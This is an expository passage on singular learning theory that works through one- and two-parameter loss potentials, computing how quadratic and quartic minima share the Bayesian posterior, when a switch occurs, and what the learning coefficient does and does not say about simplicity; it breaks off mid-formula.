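# One- and two-parameter loss potentials in which minima compete for the Bayesian posterior

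## Background: the posterior, the free energy and the learning coefficient

Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over a model's possible parameter values and updates it as data arrive. The updated distribution is called the posterior. The loss measures how badly each parameter value predicts the data, and the posterior concentrates where the loss is low. If the loss has two separate minima, the posterior has a peak near each, and the share of probability around each peak can change with the number of data points. Most of the probability may at first lie near a minimum that is slightly higher but very flat, then shift to a lower, narrower one as the data accumulate.

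Singular learning theory describes this trade-off for large samples. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed most of it and set it out in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018). Much of the recent interest in it is due to neural networks, whose minima are usually flat in ways that classical statistics does not allow for. The theory approximates integrals that nobody can compute for a real network. With only one or two parameters, we can compute them exactly or nearly so, which makes a small loss function, often called a potential, a good place to check the approximation.

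### Loss, posterior and evidence

Suppose that n data points X₁, …, Xₙ come independently from a distribution q(x). A model assigns each point a probability density p(x|w), which depends on a parameter w, and a prior density φ(w) fixes the weight of each w before any data arrive. The empirical loss is the average negative log-likelihood over the sample:

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(Xᵢ|w).

The likelihood of the whole sample is then exp(−nLₙ(w)), and Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w).

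Lₙ is random because it depends on the sample. The cases that follow replace it with its average over samples, the loss L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx, in nats per data point. The posterior here is therefore proportional to exp(−nL(w)) φ(w), and sampling noise is left until after the potentials have been explained. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) often makes the same replacement when comparing regions of a small network's parameter space. With this replacement, n is just an adjustable parameter. At n = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as n grows the posterior narrows onto the lowest points of L.

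A potential can come from a simple statistical model, such as a normal distribution with unknown mean w and known variance ½. If the true mean is 0, the loss is L(w) = w² plus a constant. The constant changes exp(−nL) by the same factor at every w, so it cancels from the posterior, and a potential need only be given up to a constant.

The factor that turns "proportional to" into "equal to" is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood:

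Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw.

Its negative logarithm, F = −log Z, is the free energy. High evidence means low free energy.

### Posterior shares

Now divide the parameter space into K neighbourhoods W₁, …, W_K, each around one minimum. Integrating over Wₖ alone gives the local evidence Zₖ and the local free energy Fₖ = −log Zₖ. The integral over the whole space is the sum of the integrals over the parts, so the fraction of posterior probability that lies in Wₖ, its posterior share, is

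Zₖ / Z = exp(−Fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Fⱼ).

The neighbourhood with the lowest local free energy has the largest share of the posterior. With two neighbourhoods, the log-odds of the first against the second are F₂ − F₁, so the first has a share of 73% when this difference is 1 nat, 95% when it is 3 nats and 99.3% when it is 5 nats. It is therefore safe to treat the posterior as concentrated in the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy when the difference is several nats, but not when it is a fraction of a nat.

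For the shares to add up, the prior inside each neighbourhood must keep its original scale. Chen and colleagues rescale it to integrate to 1 within each region, so they must add back a constant, minus the log of the region's prior mass, before comparing regions. The position of the borders can also matter when n is small. Relative to exp(−nL) at the minimum, all the points at least 0.1 nats above it contribute at most 0.00005 to the evidence when n = 100, so it hardly matters which side of a border they fall on. At n = 10 the limit is 0.37, so it can matter a good deal.

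The total free energy is never far from the smallest local one. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, gives the bound

minₖ Fₖ − log K ≤ F ≤ minₖ Fₖ.

The bound holds because a sum of K positive terms is at least its largest term and at most K times that term. F equals the lower limit when all K shares are equal and approaches the upper limit when one neighbourhood holds nearly all the probability. For two minima, the limits differ by log 2, or 0.69 nats. In terms of shares, the bound means that the largest of the K shares is at least 1/K. The bound is useful because F can be hundreds of nats, in which case replacing it with the smallest Fₖ changes it very little. It does not determine how the probability is split when two local free energies are close.

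### The learning coefficient and the multiplicity

What makes one local free energy lower than another at the same loss is the amount of room near the minimum. Let w\* be the minimum in a neighbourhood, and let V(ε) be the prior volume of the parameters there whose loss is within ε of L(w\*). For an analytic loss (one that equals its own power series near each point), this volume shrinks according to a fixed law as ε goes to 0:

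V(ε) ≈ a ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the positive integer m is the multiplicity, and a is a positive constant. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) uses this law to define λ for a single minimum, whereas Watanabe's original definition covers the whole parameter space. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so the minimum has many near-optimal parameters around it.

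For the loss w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, as Levine (2026) shows in *Math for AI Safety*, so λ = ½, and m = 1 because the volume has no logarithmic factor. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the length from 0.2 to 0.02. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of bits. When the tolerance ε is already small, halving it means that specifying the parameter takes λ more bits, which is half a bit here.

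In d dimensions, a quadratic minimum, one whose matrix of second derivatives is invertible, has λ = d/2 and m = 1. A degenerate minimum, where the matrix is not invertible, has λ below d/2. Statisticians call a model regular when its best parameter is unique and is a quadratic minimum, and singular otherwise. A multiplicity m above 1 is possible only with at least two parameters. The standard example is w₁²w₂², which has two crossing valleys.

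Rescaling the coordinates does not change λ. For example, substituting w = 2u turns the loss w² into 4u². The second derivative rises from 2 to 8 and the interval of parameters with loss below ε halves in length, but that length still scales as √ε. The evidence does not change either, because the prior density per unit of u doubles. Curvature and prior density therefore affect the evidence only in combination, which for a quadratic minimum in one dimension is φ(w\*)/√L″(w\*).

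Both λ and m can also be computed algebraically. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees a change of variables that turns the excess loss L(w) − L(w\*), near any point, into a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). It also multiplies the prior by powers |u₁|^h₁ ⋯ |u_d|^h_d. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of ratios that tie for smallest. The loss w² already has this form, with k = 1 and h = 0, so the ratio is again ½. Because the exponents are whole numbers, λ is always rational.

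### The free energy expansion

The step from volume to evidence is short. Slice the neighbourhood by excess loss ε instead of by position, and the local evidence becomes

Z = exp(−nL(w\*)) ∫ n exp(−nε) V(ε) dε,

with ε running from 0 upwards. The factor exp(−nε) cuts off everything much above ε = 1/n, so for large n only the small-ε law for V counts. Put in V = aε^λ and the integral equals a Γ(λ+1) n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to fractions. If V has a logarithmic factor as well, it turns into (log n)^(m−1) to leading order. Taking minus the logarithm gives

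F = nL(w\*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

For w² with a uniform prior on the interval, the free energy is exactly F = ½ log n + 0.121 − log erf(√n). The last term comes from the ends of the interval and is below 0.005 by n = 4. At n = 100, F is 2.42, where ½ log n is 2.30 and the constant is nearly all the rest.

Watanabe's theorem covers the harder case, in which the loss is random. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) states it with Lₙ in place of L and a random remainder that converges in distribution. For an averaged potential, the version for a fixed function is enough, and *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) states it for integrals of exp(−Nf). Averaging the random free energy over samples does not change λ or m, and *Recent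 Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) presents the two expansions together.

The 2012 paper lists four conditions:

1. The parameter space is closed and bounded, with edges that analytic functions describe.
2. The prior is a non-negative analytic function times a smooth positive one.
3. The log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and any other is analytic in the parameter, with enough finite moments.
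4. Near the optimum, the mean square of that ratio is at most a constant times its mean.

Lau and colleagues add that the expansion applies to a single minimum only if the prior is positive there and no equally good point nearby is more degenerate.

The fourth condition, relatively finite variance, holds automatically if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly or if the minimum is quadratic. Watanabe warns that it fails in general when neither is true. Neither is true of a degenerate minimum with a higher loss than its rival, because the minimum is not quadratic and no parameter near it reproduces the true distribution. Chen and colleagues assume the condition for each region. Averaged potentials do not need the condition, because it controls random fluctuations and they have none.

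The other limitation applies to every potential. The expansion is asymptotic: it describes F as n goes to infinity and puts no number on the error at n = 50 or n = 5,000. "Bounded" does not mean small, either. To compare two minima, write ΔL for the loss gap, the higher loss minus the lower, and Δλ for the coefficient gap, λ of the lower-loss minimum minus λ of the higher-loss one. The log-odds in favour of the lower-loss minimum are then

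nΔL − Δλ log n + (m_low − m_high) log log n + c,

up to terms that vanish as n grows. The constant c collects what curvature and prior density contribute on each side. Suppose Δλ = ¼. The term Δλ log n is 1.15 nats at n = 100 and only 2.30 at n = 10,000, so a constant of 1 nat is anything but negligible over that range. The double logarithm is slower still, moving from 1.53 to 2.22.

If ΔL and Δλ are both positive, the first two terms favour different minima, and the linear term eventually dominates as n grows. A switch is a change in which minimum holds more of the posterior, and the critical sample size n_cr is the n at which the shares are equal. Its formula is given with the first potential that has a loss gap. In the literature, the neighbourhoods are called "phases" and the switch a "Bayesian phase transition". *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives the same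 log-odds for two phases but combines everything after Δλ log n into a remainder of order log log n, which is correct for large n but hides c. When ΔL is zero, the minimum with the smaller λ has the lower free energy for large n, and if the λs are also equal, the one with the larger m does. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, ranks pairs (λ, m) in this order.

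Chen and colleagues call the use of an asymptotic formula at finite n a "fundamental tension" and test it on a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The formula predicted a switch from a five-sided to a six-sided arrangement of weights near n = 600, and samples from the posterior showed the switch between 600 and 700. They advise against reading much into any agreement below about n = 400. The result is encouraging evidence for one system, but it relies on a numerical sampling method and a classifier that sometimes mislabels the samples, two sources of error that are absent for a potential with a known integral.

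### Model selection, and energy against entropy

The first two terms of the expansion are familiar to statisticians from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds (d/2) log n to n times the model's lowest empirical loss. Statisticians often choose the model with the lowest BIC. The online exposition *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* fits polynomials to noisy data from a quadratic curve. The BIC is 63.09 for the straight line, 62.80 for the quadratic, 64.83 for the cubic and 87.22 for the polynomial of degree 15, although the last has the smallest loss of the four.

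In a regular model the penalty is d/2 everywhere, so only the loss distinguishes one parameter from another. In a singular model λ varies across the parameter space, so the posterior trades fit against complexity between regions, as a statistician does between separate models. Chen and colleagues therefore call this "internal model selection". *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) similarly calls the regions where the posterior concentrates "internal models". The selection is by evidence, and Watanabe's 2024 review points out that the region with the lowest free energy does not necessarily predict new data best.

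Physicists see a system in contact with a heat bath. In the dictionary of LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, the loss is the energy of a state, the sample size is the inverse temperature, the prior is the density of states and the evidence is the partition function. Few data correspond to a high temperature, at which the system wanders over many states, and many data to a low one, at which it stays near the ground state. The entropy is the logarithm of the available volume. At sample size n the available parameters are roughly those within 1/n of the minimum loss, and for m = 1 the expansion amounts to

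F ≈ nL(w\*) − log V(1/n),

an energy term minus an entropy term, with an error of log Γ(λ+1), about 0.12 nats for w².

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) made this comparison before it was applied to degenerate minima. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* argued that wide but shallow minima can be optimal when data are scarce. As Lau and colleagues point out, that work measures width by the determinant of the second-derivative matrix, which is zero at a degenerate minimum, so its formula does not apply there. For large n, the advantage of a wide quadratic bowl over a narrow one of the same dimension is a fixed number of nats, while the advantage of a minimum with a smaller λ keeps growing in proportion to log n.

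## A quadratic and a quartic minimum with equal loss

In the simplest competition between two minima, both have the same loss. Suppose one is quadratic and the other is quartic, meaning that the loss near it rises as the fourth power of the distance. Because the losses are equal, the term nΔL drops out of the log-odds, and the outcome depends only on the learning coefficients and the constant c. Two short integrals give the coefficients and c.

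### The two integrals

Take the loss aw² with a > 0. Substituting s = w√(na) turns the exponent into −s² and brings out a factor 1/√(na), so

∫ exp(−naw²) dw = √(π/(na)).

For the loss bw⁴ the substitution is s = w(nb)^(1/4), and the integral of exp(−s⁴) over the whole line is 2Γ(5/4), or about 1.813. Hence

∫ exp(−nbw⁴) dw = 2Γ(5/4)(nb)^(−1/4).

For large n, the finite width of a real neighbourhood makes almost no difference to either integral.

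The negative logarithm of the second integral is ¼ log n plus a constant, so λ is ¼ for the quartic minimum and ½ for the quadratic one, whatever the values of a and b. Volumes give the same exponents. The parameters with w⁴ below ε fill an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens it from 0.63 to 0.20, while the interval for w² shrinks tenfold. By the same argument, w^(2k) has λ = 1/(2k).

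### Posterior shares in (w+1)²(w−1)⁴

The potential

L(w) = (w+1)²(w−1)⁴

has one minimum of each kind, both with loss 0. The online exposition with the BIC comparison above uses it too, with a uniform prior on the interval from −2 to 2. It is the loss of a simple statistical model, a normal distribution with variance ½ and mean (w+1)(w−1)², when the true mean is 0.

Near w = −1, write w = −1 + u. The factor (w−1)⁴ is then close to 16, and L ≈ 16u². Near w = +1, write w = 1 + u. Now (w+1)² is close to 4, and L ≈ 4u⁴. Leaving out the prior density of ¼, which is the same on both sides, the local evidences are

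- quadratic: √(π/(16n)) ≈ 0.443 n^(−1/2)
- quartic: 2Γ(5/4)(4n)^(−1/4) ≈ 1.282 n^(−1/4)

The ratio of quartic to quadratic is about 2.89 n^(1/4).

| n | Odds, quartic to quadratic | Posterior share of the quartic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 29 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 91 | 99% |
| 100,000,000 | 289 | 99.7% |

The posterior density is equally high at the two minima because they have the same loss and the same prior density. Only the widths of the peaks differ. At n = 100, the standard deviation is about 0.13 for the quartic peak and 0.018 for the quadratic one. At n = 10,000, these fall to about 0.041 and 0.0018. The quadratic peak narrows faster, so its share of the posterior probability shrinks as n grows.

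Doubling the odds in favor of the quartic minimum takes 16 times as much data, and multiplying them by ten takes 10,000 times as much. Its share of the posterior reaches 99% at about 1.4 million data points and 99.9% at about 14 billion. In the limit of infinite data, the posterior concentrates on the minimum with the smaller λ, but at any ordinary sample size the quadratic minimum keeps a noticeable share.

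Much of the quartic lead at moderate n is not due to λ at all. The log-odds are 1.06 + ¼ log n, and the constant 1.06 is the larger of the two terms until n reaches 70. Here the constant happens to help the quartic minimum. It need not. For general coefficients a and b, and prior densities φ₂ at the quadratic minimum and φ₄ at the quartic one, the odds are

1.02 (φ₄/φ₂) a^(1/2) b^(−1/4) n^(1/4).

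If the prior density is 20 times higher at the quadratic minimum than at the quartic one, the quadratic minimum holds more of the posterior until n is about 2,300, and the quartic share does not reach 90% until n is about 15 million. The rule "minimise nL + λ log n" picks the quartic minimum throughout, so when n is below about 2,300 it picks the one with less of the posterior. The posterior can therefore switch from one minimum to the other even when their losses are equal, though the switch is very gradual.

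The formulas are accurate here. Including the higher-order terms that 16u² and 4u⁴ omit raises the quadratic evidence by 0.2% and the quartic evidence by 0.8% at n = 100. Numerical integration from −2 to 2, with the two regions divided at the top of the barrier between the minima, gives a quartic share of 84% at n = 10, the same as the formula. At n = 1, integration gives 73% and the formula gives 74%, but this agreement is partly luck, because the formulas understate both integrals by more than a tenth and the errors nearly cancel. Having only one parameter favors an asymptotic formula. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in a network with very many parameters the error at finite n can be very large, and that the guarantee also requires the degeneracy to be exact.

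### The same minimum in another coordinate

The advantage of the quartic minimum depends on the coordinate in which the prior is uniform. Take the loss w⁴ on its own, with a uniform prior from −1 to 1, and let u = w². The loss becomes u², an ordinary parabola, with u running from 0 to 1. The prior changes as well. The probability that w² lies below u is √u, so the prior density of u is 1/(2√u), which grows without limit as u approaches 0. The evidence is the same in either coordinate:

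∫ ½ exp(−nw⁴) dw = ∫ ½ u^(−1/2) exp(−nu²) du,

where w runs from −1 to 1 and u from 0 to 1. In terms of w, the prior is even and the loss is unusually flat. In terms of u, the loss is quadratic and the prior piles up at its minimum. The rule (h + 1)/(2k) gives λ = ¼ both times, with k = 2 and h = 0 for w, and with k = 1 and h = −½ for u. It makes no difference that u covers only one side of its minimum. Substituting w|w| for w² covers both sides and produces the same inverse-square-root density.

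If the prior is uniform in u instead, the evidence becomes ½√(π/n) and λ rises to ½. One example is a normal model with variance ½ and a mean between 0 and 1, where the true mean is 0. Writing the mean as u or as w² gives exactly the same distributions, but at n = 10,000 the evidence is 0.0089 if the prior is uniform in u and 0.091 if it is uniform in w.

This is consistent with the theorem that a change of coordinates leaves λ the same. Graziani (2026) states in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* that the change must be analytic in both directions and the prior must be positive at the point. Lau and colleagues' proof for smooth changes requires the factor by which the change stretches volumes to stay between two positive constants. For u = w² that factor is 2|w|, which is zero at the minimum. Squaring w therefore changes λ, unless the prior is transformed too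 and allowed to become infinite. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) accordingly defines λ for the model, the true distribution and the prior together.

The Jeffreys prior removes the quartic minimum's advantage. It weights each parameter value by the square root of its Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution changes with the parameter. For the normal model with mean (w+1)(w−1)², this weight is proportional to the absolute slope of the mean, which is 4 at w = −1 and shrinks to zero as 4|u| near w = +1. The evidence is then proportional to √(π/n) at both minima, so each holds half of the posterior for all but the smallest n.

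The Jeffreys prior gives the two minima equal weight because it in effect spreads probability evenly over values of the mean. The mean runs once through small values of both signs as w passes −1, and it falls to zero and rises again as w passes +1, covering the small positive values twice. The factor 2.89 n^(1/4) therefore comes from spreading the prior evenly over w, where a long stretch of parameters near +1 gives almost the same mean.

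Whether that is a defect depends on what λ is supposed to measure. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) treat the dependence as intended. They consider a sender who transmits a description of a distribution, then the data encoded using that distribution. Descriptions that fill more of the parameter space get shorter codes. If the model can reproduce the true distribution, the message exceeds the ideal length by the same λ and m terms as in the free energy, up to a bounded remainder. At a million data points, λ log n is about 5 bits for λ = ¼ and 10 bits for λ = ½. The code is short for whatever is simple "according to the model's own implicit bias", and Urdshals and colleagues contrast it with a code based on an even spread over distributions, such as the Jeffreys prior gives for a regular model. People normally specify a neural network's prior over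 its weights, so an even spread over parameters is less arbitrary there than it looks in a one-parameter example, but λ still depends on that choice.

### Does a small λ mean a simple function?

In (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, the minima w = −1 and w = +1 give the same normal distribution, with mean 0. The posterior's preference for the smaller λ therefore cannot be a preference for a simpler function, though expositions of singular learning theory often describe it as a form of Occam's razor. Minima that tie for the lowest loss can define different distributions only if the model cannot reproduce the true distribution, because otherwise they all define the true one.

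Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects more broadly that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, that is, predict well on data they were not trained on. A large network can fit its training data with many different functions, most of which would predict badly on other data. An Occam's razor explanation needs to show that the posterior favours a small λ and that a small λ goes with a simple function. Skalse accepts the first claim for large n but denies that the second follows from the mathematics: "There is no necessary connection between these two things".

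The supporting example is a 15-parameter machine that produces polynomials of degree up to four. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two parameters, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. The only data point is x = 1, y = 1, which the constant 1 and x⁴ fit equally well. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ of the natural solutions, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, and that the machine is therefore biased towards the more complicated function.

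The example does not support this. With that one data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. The constant term enters the sum as a plain parameter, so the sum can serve as a coordinate, and the loss is quadratic in it. Every exact fit therefore has λ = ½, including the constant function and x⁴.

The claim still fails if the inputs are spread out so that the data determine all five coefficients. Each coefficient then adds ½ to λ whether or not its true value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the machine can produce, and only the multiplicity m varies. A coefficient that is a product of j parameters and has a true value of zero has j tied ratios of ½, which raises m by j − 1. This makes m = 11 if the true function is the constant 1 and m = 7 if it is x⁴. The free energy is therefore lower for the constant by 4 log log n, which is a difference in the opposite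 direction from the one claimed.

A smaller coefficient λ does not always mean a simpler function, because λ also depends on how the model parametrizes the function. Suppose a model predicts y = w²x plus normal noise. If the true function is zero, the loss is proportional to w⁴ and λ = ¼. If the true function is y = x, the minima at w = ±1 are quadratic and λ = ½, so the simpler function has the smaller coefficient. Now suppose the model predicts y = (1 − w²)x plus the same noise. The function y = x is then at w = 0, where the minimum is quartic and λ = ¼, and the zero function is at w = ±1, where the minima are quadratic and λ = ½.

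Graziani gives a natural case of the first kind, a small network that computes b·aʳ·xʳ from two weights a and b, with r at least 2. The zero function has λ = 1/(2r), and every other function the network produces at interior parameters has λ = ½. Networks built from products of weights may often behave like this, but that depends on their architecture and has to be established separately.

The researchers who replied to Skalse mostly conceded this point. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, doubted the calculation for x⁴ but agreed that some model would show the effect. He answered that λ measures how complex it is to represent a distribution with the parameters of a particular model. This is close to the interpretation given earlier, the number of bits needed to refine a parameter that is already nearly right. Murfet said λ was never meant to measure the complexity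 of a function in itself, as Kolmogorov complexity does (the length of the shortest program that computes the function).

Murfet also rejected the idea that a small λ just means a large region of parameter space, and the potential (w+1)²(w−1)⁴ supports his view. Extending the interval's upper end from +2 to +20 raises the prior probability on the quartic side of the barrier from 58% to 92%. But the posterior odds at n = 100 do not change, because the prior density falls equally at both minima and the loss on the added stretch is too high for it to contribute noticeably.

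The same exchange separated two questions about generalisation. The first question is how a model with more parameters than data points can predict well, given that classical criteria such as the BIC would penalise it heavily. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about the large-sample limit and about treating training as Bayesian. The second question is why neural networks in particular predict well on the data people actually give them. Murfet agreed that the theory has no deep answer to this yet, and Skalse replied that this was essentially the criticism. They also agreed that the theory looks more useful for studying abrupt changes during learning.

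They still disagree about where to look for the missing part. Skalse complains that the theory "abstracts away" from the prior and from the map that takes parameters to functions. He would rather study that map directly, since it appears to assign far more parameter settings to simple functions than to complicated ones. This criticism is a little unfair because λ is computed from the map, as the w²x and (1 − w²)x models show. But the theorem takes λ as given and does not explain why a network's map should give simple functions small values of λ. Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, points out that research on the map is itself learning theory for singular models, and that anyone can ask how it relates to λ.

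Some replies offered reasons to expect a connection in real networks. Liam Carroll, who has written expositions of the theory, called the polynomial machine pathological and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to be reasonably well correlated in practice. Skalse agreed with both points. Another commenter sketched a mechanism. Suppose a network with four hidden neurons is learning from data generated by a network with three. The learner has a spare neuron, so it can continuously redistribute the computation among its neurons without changing the output. It would not have this freedom if the data came from a four-neuron network, so data from the smaller network give it a smaller λ. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that "simple" means "computable by a small network", which is close to its conclusion.

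Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters and many points in training. They then compressed the models, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits, until the loss had risen by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less compression, and for reduced precision the relation was roughly linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect how precisely the weights have to be specified, which is also how w⁴ and w² differ. The measurements do not test whether networks that need less precision compute simpler functions.

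## A quartic minimum with slightly higher loss than a quadratic one

When the two minima have equal loss, the quartic minimum's share of the posterior keeps growing relative to the quadratic one's as the sample size n increases. If the quartic minimum's loss is higher by even a small ΔL, the penalty nΔL eventually outweighs that gain, but the quartic minimum can still hold more of the posterior over a long range of n before then. This is the simplest potential in which a difference in λ makes the posterior switch from one minimum to the other.

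### The share of the higher well

Let the parameter space consist of two separate intervals, each of length 2, and let w be the distance from the centre of whichever interval the parameter is in. The loss is w² on the first interval and ΔL + w⁴ on the second, and the prior density is the same on both. A simple model has this loss, up to a constant. The data are points in the plane, normally distributed around (0, 0) with variance ½ in each coordinate. The model has the same distribution except for its mean, which is (w, 0) on the first interval and (w², √ΔL) on the second. Its loss, up to the constant, is the squared distance between its mean and the true mean.

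With a = b = 1, the integrals for w² and w⁴ give local evidences proportional to 1.772 n^(−1/2) and 1.813 n^(−1/4) exp(−nΔL). The log-odds of the quartic well are therefore

−nΔL + ¼ log n + 0.0225,

where 0.0225 is the logarithm of 1.813/1.772. The only approximation is to integrate over the whole line instead of stopping at the ends of the intervals. At n = 10 this changes each evidence by less than one part in 100,000.

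For ΔL = 0.001 the shares are as follows.

| n | Log-odds of the quartic well | Its posterior share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 100 | 1.07 | 75% |
| 250 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 1,911 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 3,000 | −0.98 | 27% |
| 4,300 | −2.19 | 10% |
| 5,000 | −2.85 | 5% |
| 6,800 | −4.57 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −7.67 | 0.05% |

Each additional data point lowers the quartic well's log posterior odds against the quadratic well by ΔL nats and raises them by about 1/(4n) nats. The quartic well's share of the posterior therefore rises until n = 1/(4ΔL), which is 250 here, and then falls, though it stays above one half until n is about 1,911.

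The quartic well's share never gets near 90%, because the quadratic well always has at least 24%, so the posterior does not settle on the quartic well at any sample size. The quadratic well does eventually take almost all of the posterior, but the data must increase about 3.6 times from the switch before the quartic share falls to 1%. Watanabe describes the posterior as jumping from one neighbourhood to another as the sample grows. That is fair when n is measured on a scale of millions, but between n = 1,000 and n = 5,000 both wells matter.

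A smaller loss gap gives the quartic well a longer lead and a higher peak.

| ΔL | n at the peak | Peak share | n_cr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 64% | 122 |
| 0.001 | 250 | 76% | 1,911 |
| 0.0001 | 2,500 | 85% | 25,600 |
| 0.00001 | 25,000 | 91% | 319,000 |

Each tenfold cut in ΔL multiplies the peak odds by only 10^(1/4), or 1.78, because the two minima differ in λ by ¼. The peak reaches 90% only if ΔL is below about 0.000015.

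### Solving for the critical sample size

For two minima with any loss gap ΔL and coefficient gap Δλ, and with equal multiplicities, the shares are equal when

nΔL = Δλ log n + c.

Here c counts in favour of the higher-loss minimum, so its sign is opposite to that in the background section's general log-odds formula.

Because n appears both on its own and inside a logarithm, isolating it requires the Lambert W function rather than ordinary algebra. W(z) is a number that satisfies W e^W = z. For z between −1/e and 0 there are two such real numbers, one between −1 and 0, written W₀(z), and one below −1, written W₋₁(z). In the online handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, W₀ is the increasing solution and W₋₁ the decreasing one. They meet at z = −1/e, where the equation has the double root −1 (Corless and Jeffrey, *The Lambert W Function*).

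To use it, divide the crossing equation by Δλ and take exponentials of both sides. This gives

exp(nΔL/Δλ) = n exp(c/Δλ).

Now move the n-dependent factors to one side and multiply by −ΔL/Δλ:

(−nΔL/Δλ) exp(−nΔL/Δλ) = −(ΔL/Δλ) exp(−c/Δλ).

The left side has the form W e^W with W = −nΔL/Δλ. Hence

n_cr = −(Δλ/ΔL) W₋₁(−(ΔL/Δλ) exp(−c/Δλ)).

For the two wells with ΔL = 0.001, the argument is −0.003656 and W₋₁ is −7.646. Multiplying by −250 gives 1,911.

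Without software for W₋₁, one can find the larger root by guessing n, computing (Δλ log n + c)/ΔL, and repeating with the result. Starting from 1,000, this gives 1,749, then 1,889, 1,908 and 1,911. Near the root, each step divides the error by about eight.

The other solution, W₀, is −0.00367 and gives n = 0.92. According to the formula, the quartic well overtakes the quadratic one here as n increases, but this crossing has no meaning for the real posterior. The approximate evidence n^(−1/2) grows without limit as n approaches 0, while the true evidence of a well cannot exceed its prior probability, which is one half for both. Over an interval from −1 to 1, the average of w⁴ is 1/5 and the average of w² is 1/3, so the quartic well moves ahead as soon as n exceeds 0 and there is no lower crossing. If the intervals ran from −2 to 2, there would be a lower crossing at about n = 0.9, because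 w⁴ is larger than w² throughout the added length. The behavior below one data point therefore depends on where the wells end, and λ and c contain no information about that.

In the separate wells, c is nearly zero, so the rule "minimise nL + λ log n", which leaves it out, gives 1,885 instead of 1,911. The two values are close because both coefficients were set to 1. If the wells were 16w² and 0.001 + 4w⁴, the shapes found near the minima of (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, the constant would be 1.06 and the switch would come at about 3,070, but the rule would still give 1,885. Near a switch, an extra nat in c raises n_cr by somewhat more than 1/ΔL data points, so a small loss gap makes the critical sample size very sensitive to curvature and prior density.

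### When there is no switch

The log-odds of the higher-loss minimum peak at n = Δλ/ΔL, where they equal

Δλ (log(Δλ/ΔL) − 1) + c.

If this is negative, the higher-loss minimum never leads. The argument of W is then below −1/e, where W has no real value. Rearranged, the condition for a switch is

ΔL < Δλ exp(c/Δλ − 1).

For the quadratic and quartic wells, the right side is about 0.10. If the loss at the quartic minimum is higher than at the quadratic one by more than this, the quartic well has less posterior mass at every n, despite its smaller λ.

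The limit of 0.10 is rough, because at that loss gap the peak comes at about n = 2.5, where the ends of the intervals matter. With the exact integrals from −1 to 1, the quartic well has the larger posterior share over a short range of n for any ΔL below 1/3 − 1/5, or 0.133. But for gaps between 0.10 and 0.133 its share never reaches 51%, so the lead that the formula misses is very small.

The prior can also remove a switch. At ΔL = 0.001, the log-odds in favor of the quartic minimum peak at 1.15 nats, so a prior density more than 3.2 times higher at the quadratic minimum keeps the quartic one from ever being favored. The two-term rule would still predict a switch at n = 1,885.

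Published statements of the rule tend to omit this condition. Chen and colleagues consider two phases with equal constants, where the second has the lower loss. They state in their appendix that a critical sample size exists if and only if the second phase has the larger λ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the rule to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall in reward relative to the best possible policy. It too infers a critical data set size from positive gaps in both regret and λ.

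With equal constants the crossing equation becomes n/log n = Δλ/ΔL. For n above 1 the left side is at least e, about 2.72, so a crossing requires Δλ/ΔL to be at least e, not just that both gaps be positive. Omitting this condition is harmless in the autoencoder of Chen and colleagues, where the ratios for the two transitions they work through are about 56 and 73, but it matters in small examples with a large loss gap.

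### Carroll's raised minimum

One such example is in Liam Carroll's exposition, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor*. It modifies (w+1)²(w−1)⁴ to

(w+1)²((w − 1 − h)⁴ − k),

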